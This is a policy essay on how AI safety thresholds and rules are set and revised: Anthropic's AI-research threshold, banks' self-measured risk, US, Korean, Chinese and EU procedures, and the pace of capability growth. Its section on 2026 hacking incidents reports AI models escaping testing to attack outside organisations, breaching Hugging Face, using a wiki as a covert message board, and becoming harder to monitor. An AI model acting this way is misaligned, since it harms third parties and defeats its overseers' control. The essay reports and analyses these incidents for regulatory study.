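### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed one of its own thresholds, for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation.

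Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year.

The company changed this definition repeatedly while its models were getting closer to meeting it. In early February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier research threshold, but warned that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced a new definition. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubled progress, not doubled researcher productivity. In July it added that AI's contribution wouldn't count if it only kept progress steady while other factors slowed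 it down.

Each clarification made sense, since the company wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress. The April and July changes also resolved an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in its public August risk report. METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. With a ninefold baseline, that would be about a 76-fold gain in a year, slightly below the 81-fold needed. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the last change to the definition, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

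METR then spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the change (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall pace of its research and on the models it expected to build, not on the abilities of its existing models. The statement is therefore compatible with what it had written a day earlier, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them. METR listed forecasts for future models among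 the material it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions.

This episode is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a company will never declare its own threshold met. Anthropic could have waited for more data or adjusted the definition again. Instead, it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which is the cautious way to read an ambiguous result. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had to warn investors about risks, which may have encouraged it to be frank.

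But by then Anthropic had already weakened the consequences. At this threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, to run ambitious security projects, to test its models' alignment systematically, and to publish risk reports with outside review. These measures are substantial, but none requires it to stop. The promise to delay applies only in the situations described in the appendix, and clear evidence of a lead is hard to get when OpenAI and Google are competing closely. For now, Anthropic says it is "evaluating the implications".

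### Should companies write these rules?

One argument for self-written rules is that companies see the evidence first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the night before, after tests over the previous few days. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a critical model while it is still in development. A regulator waiting for a report on the finished model would have learned of the problem much later.

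Companies can also revise their rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the 19 weeks from 24 February to 8 July 2026. JTC 21 needed almost three and a half years to get one standard cited, and the AI Office apparently hasn't changed the code since it came out.

A further argument is that a public promise changes what happens inside the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped METR develop the idea in 2023, says such promises were meant to be "forcing functions". A company that has said it can't safely train a certain kind of model without certain protections has a reason to build them in time.

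A company's promise to have protections ready by a deadline only works if missing the deadline has real consequences. The promise puts much less pressure on managers if they expect to revise the policy when the protections aren't ready. A company that can fix a bad rule in weeks can also remove an inconvenient one just as quickly, and outsiders often can't tell which it has done because the evidence behind the change belongs to the company.

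### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking regulators have tried something similar, and economists have measured the results. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Regulators hoped this would match capital to risk more closely than a standard formula would.

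Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany to compare loans under banks' own models with loans under the standard formula. Banks switched to their own models gradually, one group of loans after another, so the researchers could compare both kinds of loan within the same bank at the same time, which held much else constant.

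In the 2016 working-paper version, they found that the default rates banks estimated for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that predicted 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers would have seen 25 to 30. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet the banks held less capital against them.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave the regulator. Without that evidence, honest mistakes could explain the low estimates, especially during a financial crisis. The underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it. Large banks also expanded their lending at the expense of smaller ones that hadn't adopted the new approach.

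AI developers have a similar incentive to understate risk. A company that places its model just below a tier can release it sooner and with cheaper safeguards, much as a bank with a low risk estimate can lend more with the same capital. The study shows that regulated companies have understated their risk when they measured it themselves and a lower figure saved them money, but it doesn't show that AI developers do so.

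In some respects the banks had less freedom. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models before use, whereas the AI Office doesn't approve tiers in advance. Regulators also had a standard formula, and under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms a bank's own models can't bring its measured risk below 72.5 per cent of what that formula gives. The code has no standard tiers that could be used to set a similar minimum.

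Developers compare favourably with banks on openness. Banks kept their models confidential, while anyone can read successive versions of a safety framework and object to changes, as GovAI and several bloggers have done. A leading developer may also fear the damage from a serious incident more than a bank fears a few extra defaults, although banks had reputations to protect too.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Some borrowers default every year, so the researchers could check thousands of predictions against what happened. Safety frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes that haven't occurred, so there is no record of outcomes to check a company's estimate against. A developer could understate such a risk for years before anyone had the figures to prove it.

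## Who updates AI rules in the United States, South Korea and China?

California and South Korea both use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most capable models, ten times the EU's figure. A 2023 US executive order had already used the same number. Only the legislature can change the threshold in California, while the government can change it by decree in South Korea. A federal department could have changed it under the US order. China puts many of its technical details into mandatory national standards, which a state-led committee drafts.

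### California: a department advises, the legislature decides

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A company counts as a "large frontier developer" if its annual gross revenue also exceeds $500 million (Goodwin, 2025).

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, which they must review every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law's findings, which ETO AGORA's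 *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, favour incentives that protect consumers and also "leverage industry expertise". This helps explain why the law lets the companies decide what goes in the frameworks.

A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must report incidents but needn't publish a framework. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations has neither duty, however capable the model is. Which duties apply therefore depends on the computing and revenue thresholds, both of which are in the statute.

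The legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, so they required the California Department of Technology to recommend whether and how to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (Morrison Foerster, 2025). According to Steptoe, the department must base its advice on input from interested parties, technological developments and international standards. The legislature may ignore the recommendation, and if it agrees, it still has to pass a bill for the governor to sign. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028.

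As of early December 2026, the legislature appears not to have changed the definitions, and the department's first recommendation is still a few weeks away. The recommendation is difficult because, by Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold. If the company counts operations as the law does, those models aren't frontier models in California. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold.

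### The agency that SB 1047 would have empowered

California came close to giving an agency this decision in 2024. SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models", which it also defined partly by compute. In its analysis of the bill, a State Assembly committee proposed amendments that would have let a new Frontier Model Division, under a Board of Frontier Models, update that definition from 2027. Developers would have needed outside audits from 2028.

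California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it picked out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold, so the threshold alone can't have been decisive. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties and leaves the definitions with the legislature.

There is a good case for each arrangement. A specialised division could have proposed a new threshold whenever the evidence changed, without waiting for the legislative calendar. But the threshold determines which companies the law covers, so officials could have exempted every developer in the state by raising it far enough, without a vote by any elected representative. SB 53 avoids this risk, but its procedure is slower and lawmakers may not act on the advice.

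### New York: the same definitions and a new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

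The final text of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states, and both laws define catastrophic risk the same way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act* says only that the amendments align "some key" definitions.

New York's legislature rewrote its law 14 weeks after the governor signed the first version, faster than any revision of the EU's technical details so far. But the governor and the legislature had agreed on the changes in advance, and no company was yet following the old text. A dispute over where to set the threshold would probably take longer.

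New York's law differs from California's mainly in creating a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office reports to the head of the department and may adopt rules as needed to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Polk adds that the office may accept compliance with federal laws or guidance as an alternative way to report incidents.

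An agency normally can't contradict the law it implements, so the office presumably can't replace a threshold the legislature enacted. It could still decide what an incident report must contain, or perhaps which operations count toward a model's total. A strict counting rule could bring a model under the law even if the threshold stayed the same.

New York copied California so that developers wouldn't have to follow two different laws. If California later accepts a recommendation to change its definitions, the two laws will differ until New York acts too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, so advocates of a change would have a third legislature to persuade. The report defends this kind of law by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can, but the threshold that decides who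 must publish a framework also goes out of date.

Congress could also stop the states from acting. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final scope, such a law could make several of California's yearly recommendations pointless.

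### Washington: from the Commerce Department to the NSA

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace that threshold with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had never voted on the threshold, so Trump could remove both it and the department's power to revise it without new legislation.

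Trump set a different threshold in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", which the government identifies by their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials measure that ability with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, then decides which models are covered.

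Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence.

The order moved the decision away from the Commerce Department, which houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The officials designing the tests must consult NIST, but the order doesn't list it among the bodies the NSA director consults before deciding on the threshold. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) predicts that the process will operate as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking a civilian agency would normally go through.

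Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, and the NSA can raise or lower its standard as soon as test results justify it. But outsiders can't tell when or why it has done so. The White House announced in August that it had completed the framework on time, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The public still hadn't seen the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At least three of the companies it concerns could therefore comment on it, but independent researchers, who might have found different faults, could not.

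### What NIST and its AI centre do now

NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards but cannot impose them on developers. Its AI centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre works with companies to test AI models. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Even when a model identified a question as one that might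 be dangerous, it usually answered.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied much of the expertise in building tests. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labour is sensible if the government has enough people to do its share. The test has no automatic legal effect, so even a worryingly high score on DualChem doesn't make a model subject to any of the laws described here.

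CAISI may not have enough people. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

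Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could be true, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has softened the reports while they remain unpublished.

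On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days (until 28 November) to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If agencies put the definition into their rules, it could affect which systems those rules cover. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. The Associated Press describes a voluntary safety pact from that month under which companies are to police themselves, and notes that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

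### South Korea: a threshold set by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an Enforcement Decree that supplies many of its details. The Act requires safety measures for very large models but leaves the size threshold to the decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. According to Cooley (2026), operators of these "high-performance" systems may have to plan how they will manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life.

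The decree's figure of 10^26 is the total number of operations used in training, but some accounts misreport it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as a speed, 10^26 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 320 billion of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example.

To qualify, a system must cross the compute threshold, use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Ministry of Science and ICT fills in more of the details through notices, which rank below the decree. Its draft safety notice combined the compute threshold with additional risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts. The ministry therefore has a good deal of discretion even if the threshold never changes.

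The ministry drafts the decree and collects comments, and the cabinet and the president approve it without a vote in parliament. The ministry published the first draft in September 2025 and held explanatory sessions and consultations that month. The decree became binding only about four months after the draft was published. The government could presumably revise it the same way, but it doesn't appear to have changed the threshold since.

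Companies used the consultation to ask for changes. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, wanted more precise definitions and had "serious concerns" about the transparency duties, the impact assessments and how the ministry would decide which systems were high-impact. The ministry was fairly sympathetic, since its job includes promoting the industry. Chambers and Partners reports that the ministry designed the draft to prioritise AI development and reduce the compliance burden. That may be good economic policy, but it gives the ministry a reason to keep the threshold high.

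The South Korean ministry chose the 10^26 threshold partly because of the American standard. By then Trump had revoked the federal version, though California was about to enact the same number. California's Department of Technology must now consider international standards in its recommendations, and South Korea's decree is one of the few available. If each government waits for the others to change the threshold, it could stay at 10^26 for years simply because they all use it.

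### China: mandatory standards from a state-led committee

On 14 March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued measures that require companies to label AI-generated content. The technical details are in a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Technical committee TC260, which is responsible for cybersecurity standards, prepared it with the state's market regulator, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

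China labels mandatory standards "GB" and recommended ones "GB/T". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes a translation, describes mandatory standards as having almost the same authority as law. Compliance staff may rely on them more than on the law, because the standards contain the practical instructions.

The instructions require the text of an image label to be at least 5 per cent as tall as the image's shortest side, or 54 pixels for an image of 1,920 by 1,080. A video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken label or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Companies must also add a hidden label to the file's data, with one value for content that AI certainly generated and others for content that it may have generated. Hidden watermarks in the content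 itself are optional.

TC260 held a public consultation on the standard from 14 September to 13 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard*. The standard is dated 28 February 2025 and took effect on 1 September, just under a year after the consultation opened. Companies had about half of that time to prepare. Unlike the EU's code on marking AI-generated content, the standard binds companies whether or not they agree to it.

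China can add details without revising the mandatory standard. On 28 August 2025, four days before the standard took effect, TC260 adopted a practice guide on hidden labels for image files. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* lists formats including JPEG and GIF. The standard seems to be unchanged. If a new image format becomes popular, the committee can issue another guide.

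The companies' part in the drafting is hard to trace. They could comment during the consultation, and Chinese technology companies take part in TC260's working groups, so they probably had some say. But the translated foreword names only the central cyberspace office, as the body that proposed and manages the standard. In Geopolitechs' view, regulators issued such detailed instructions partly because companies were frustrated with vague rules. Linklaters' *China* reports that Tencent, Douyin and DeepSeek were among the companies that had responded by the week the rules took effect. Companies may well prefer exact instructions to a vague duty, even if they had little influence over the instructions.

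### What each arrangement gains and loses

| Law or order | What is fixed at the top | Who may change the details | Procedure | Changes by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the duties | The legislature | Yearly recommendation from a department, then a bill | None apparent; first recommendation due by 1 January 2027 |
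| New York, RAISE Act | Definitions and duties | The legislature; a new office for implementing rules | A bill, or rulemaking by the office | Legislature amended the Act in March 2026, before it took effect |
| US order of 2023 | A provisional 10^26 threshold, set by the president | The Commerce Department | Rulemaking | Department proposed a rule in 2024; president revoked the order in January 2025 |
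| US order of June 2026 | A voluntary procedure, set by the president | The NSA director | Classified tests and consultation inside the government | Government completed the framework in August; threshold secret |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety duties for models above a threshold | The president and cabinet; the ministry for notices | Ministry draft, public comments, cabinet approval | Decree set 10^26 in January 2026; no later change apparent |
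| China, labelling rules | A duty to label, set by four authorities | TC260 and the state bodies above it | Draft, public consultation, official issue | Standard in force since September 2025; practice guides added |

Suppose researchers showed in February 2027 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become as dangerous as the law assumes those above 10^26 to be. South Korea could lower its threshold by the summer if it worked as fast as it did on the first decree. In California, the finding would come just after the department's first deadline for recommendations, and its next recommendation would be due by 1 January 2028. A bill passed in 2028 would normally take effect in January 2029. California's lawmakers could act without waiting for the department, but they would not have to.

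The NSA could respond within days, because its director must consult only a few other officials. But its response would cover only cyber capabilities, and a developer could decline to take part. China would need about a year for a new mandatory standard, judging by the one on labelling, and less for a practice guide.

A faster process for updating rules also makes bad changes easier. A developer that wanted California to drop its threshold would have to publicly win majorities in both houses of the legislature and the governor's signature. In South Korea, it would have to persuade a ministry that already wants the industry to grow, and then the cabinet. At the federal level in the United States, one president removed his predecessor's threshold on his first day in office.

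An agency with its own rulemaking power, as SB 1047 proposed, falls somewhere in between. It can hire specialists and act at any time of year, and it normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments first. But it needs money and some independence to work well, and CAISI currently seems short of both. New York's office will be the closest American test of the idea when it starts work in January 2027, although it probably can't change the threshold itself.

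## Do the updates keep pace with AI capabilities?

Since 2024 the EU has produced a harmonised standard, a code of practice for general-purpose models and an amendment to the AI Act, so we can now compare how long each took. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act under the AI Act yet, so the table gives an estimate of how long one would take.

| Route | Start | Result | Time |
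|---|---|---|---|
| The original AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Publication, 12 July 2024 | 39 months |
| Harmonised standards | Commission's request, May 2023 | First citation, 14 October 2026; the other main standards due by the end of 2026 | 41 months for the first |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Start of drafting, autumn 2024 | Final text, 10 July 2025 | About 9 months |
| Delegated act | None yet | None yet | Perhaps 15 to 18 months |
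| Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Publication, 24 July 2026 | 8 months |

The time estimate for a delegated act is based on a deadline in the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council gave the Commission until 2 August 2027, about a year after the law took effect, to adopt delegated acts on overlapping product rules, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The objection period then adds three to six months.

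Legislators delegate technical details partly to save time. But the committee working on the AI Act's standards took 41 months to get one cited, slightly longer than the whole Act took to pass. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in eight months.

The comparison is a little unfair to the committee. The consultations behind the Omnibus began in April 2025, so the full process took more than 15 months. Its drafters also had an easier task, because they mostly changed dates, definitions and duties, while the committee had to work out how to test AI systems in areas where experts hadn't agreed on a method. But even counting the consultations, the legislators needed well under half as long as the committee.

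According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for quality management, the first standard would be cited around June 2030.

### How the Digital Omnibus became law in eight months

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the high-risk duties were less than nine months away. The standards were missing, and many governments hadn't yet chosen the authorities and certification bodies that would apply the rules. The Commission argued that companies would face much higher costs if the duties began on time.

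In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. The Commission then invited comments on its plans for simpler digital rules and received 513 responses that autumn. In its proposal, the Commission reported broad support for simpler rules but some disagreement over specific measures.

In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities worried that postponing the high-risk duties would weaken the protection of fundamental rights while the technology was changing quickly. The people with most to lose were those the duties would have protected, such as job applicants rejected by faulty CV-sorting software in 2027.

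Other critics wanted more than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. In her view, the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time.

The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance. Slow drafting could then have postponed the duties further, which would have given companies in the drafting committee a reason not to hurry. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas, such as the CV sorter (a 16-month delay), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (a 12-month delay).

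Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026 and on 16 June approved the text it had negotiated with the Council of the European Union. According to the Council's note on the vote, two right-wing groups had tabled 14 further amendments. Parliament would have voted on them only if it had first agreed to reopen the deal, and it adopted none. The Council had given its final approval by 29 June, EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

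That deadline probably explains much of the speed. If the legislators had missed it, companies would have had to follow rules that the Commission considered unready. Nothing comparable happened when JTC 21 missed its deadlines.

The Commission also saved time by skipping an impact assessment, which normally compares the effects of policy options. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept for the postponement, since a six-month delay was an obvious alternative to a 16-month one.

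The delay can also permanently exempt more systems from the duties. A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if the company later changes its design significantly. The maker of the CV sorter could release its software in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the accuracy requirement, as long as it made no significant design changes. Few software companies go long without changing a product, so the exemption may matter less in practice. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

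As well as delaying rules, the Omnibus banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. A company breaks them if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and it has no reasonable safeguards. The Commission's list of planned changes in November 2025 contained neither ban, so the legislators apparently added them during the eight months.

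The Commission seems to be using some of the extra time. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template in November 2026 for assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, more than ten months before the assessments become mandatory.

### How much AI changes in eight months

Eight months is fast for EU legislation, but AI models improved considerably while the Omnibus was going through. To estimate how much models improve, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

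At that rate, the best score rose by about 9.5 points between the proposal and the publication of the Omnibus. For comparison, *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best model. So the EU's fastest update took about as long as two improvements of that size.

The trend covers only roughly the last two years of the wait for the first standard, but the best score rose by about 28 points in that time.

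Progress in AI can also be measured by the price of achieving the same performance. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost €100 when the Commission proposed the Omnibus would have cost about €18 when the law was published. Some prices have fallen much faster. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 per cent accuracy fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

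The falling price may matter more to regulators than the record score. The AI Office can talk to every company that can afford a dangerous capability when there are only three, but a code of practice with about twenty signatories covers a much smaller part of the problem once thousands of people can afford it.

AI progress may also be speeding up. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. If other companies sped up as much, AI would progress about twice as much during the next eight-month procedure as during an earlier one. But METR studied only one company, and AI tends to improve fastest on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result.

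These figures don't measure how far any particular rule has fallen behind. A 9.5-point rise on the index hardly affects a rule that requires testing each new version of a CV-sorting tool, but it could make a list of dangerous hacking abilities obsolete.

The AI Office evidently follows the technology closely enough to know when a rule needs attention. Uuk reports that in November the Office briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, recent incidents and the automation of AI research. So a lack of information doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to keeping the rules up to date, at least for general-purpose models.

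### The hacking incidents of 2026

AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, describes a "seismic shift" in systemic risk, led by Anthropic's Mythos model. Some models then entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

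Governments changed very little in their rules in response to OpenAI's July disclosure. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models stayed the same, because Parliament had already approved the Omnibus, which concerned other matters. The code of practice and the compute threshold haven't changed either, and the cybersecurity standard is still unfinished. The main new text, the voluntary American executive order of 2 June, deals with advanced hacking ability but came before the disclosure.

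The EU's authorities did act, under rules that they already had:

- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 developers according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.
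- By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.
- On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said publicly that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases.
- In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
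- By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.
- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

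The AI Office sent its first formal questions within two months of OpenAI's disclosure. Even a slow investigation would affect the companies sooner than a new delegated act could. But the timing was partly luck, because legislators had decided in 2024 that the Office's enforcement powers would begin on 2 August. If the same incidents had happened a year earlier, the Office could have asked the companies to cooperate but couldn't have fined them for refusing.

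It can do so now. A company that breaks the rules, or gives misleading answers to a formal request, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Can broad duties do without updates?

The Commission has answered worries about slow updating by saying that the existing duties are broad enough. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told an interviewer that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of the most capable models, according to The News International. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains that developers of these models must address cybersecurity risks and the risk of losing human control. These duties cover a new risk, such as agents that break into Hugging Face, without anyone first having to add it to a list. The meaning of phrases such as "state of the art" also changes without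 an amendment, since good practice in 2028 will differ from good practice in 2026.

Much of this is true. The AI Office could question the companies within weeks because the legislators hadn't tried to list every possible accident. They again chose open wording in the ban on intimate images, and wrote in the preamble that they expect safeguards to match "state-of-the-art measures".

Broad duties help less when the dispute is about whether the law applies. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies were testing their models when the breaches happened. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. People familiar with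 the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission. But that exception seems to have been meant for planned trials, and it isn't obvious that a model breaking out of a closed environment counts as one. A clarifying sentence from the legislators would settle the matter faster than years in court. In November 2025 the Commission promised to work "with priority" on guidance about the research exemptions, with medical research as its main example. Eleven months later, lawyers were still arguing about how the exemption applied to frontier models.

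The companies also largely determine the state of the art. If every leading developer tested its models in an environment with the same weakness, a company whose model escaped could say that its precautions were as good as anyone's. The AI Office would then need its own experts or an agreed technical document to show that good practice required more.

Vague deadlines cause similar trouble. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Under the law alone, the Office would have to argue over whether a few weeks was too long. The code of practice sets deadlines in days for its signatories,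 and California's law sets one of 15 days, so it is much easier to tell when a company is late.

Parliament and the Council postponed the duty to ensure an "appropriate level of accuracy" in high-risk systems because the standards were missing. They evidently didn't think the broad wording was enough for companies to follow on its own.

The difference probably lies in who has to comply. Only a few companies build the most capable general-purpose models. They employ many specialists and all deal with the AI Office, which can explain in a meeting what it expects. Thousands of companies, many of them small, may sell or adapt high-risk systems, and they answer to national authorities that might each interpret "appropriate" differently. Broad duties work reasonably well for the first group, but a company like the maker of the CV sorter needs a written method to follow.

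### A fast update can also loosen a rule

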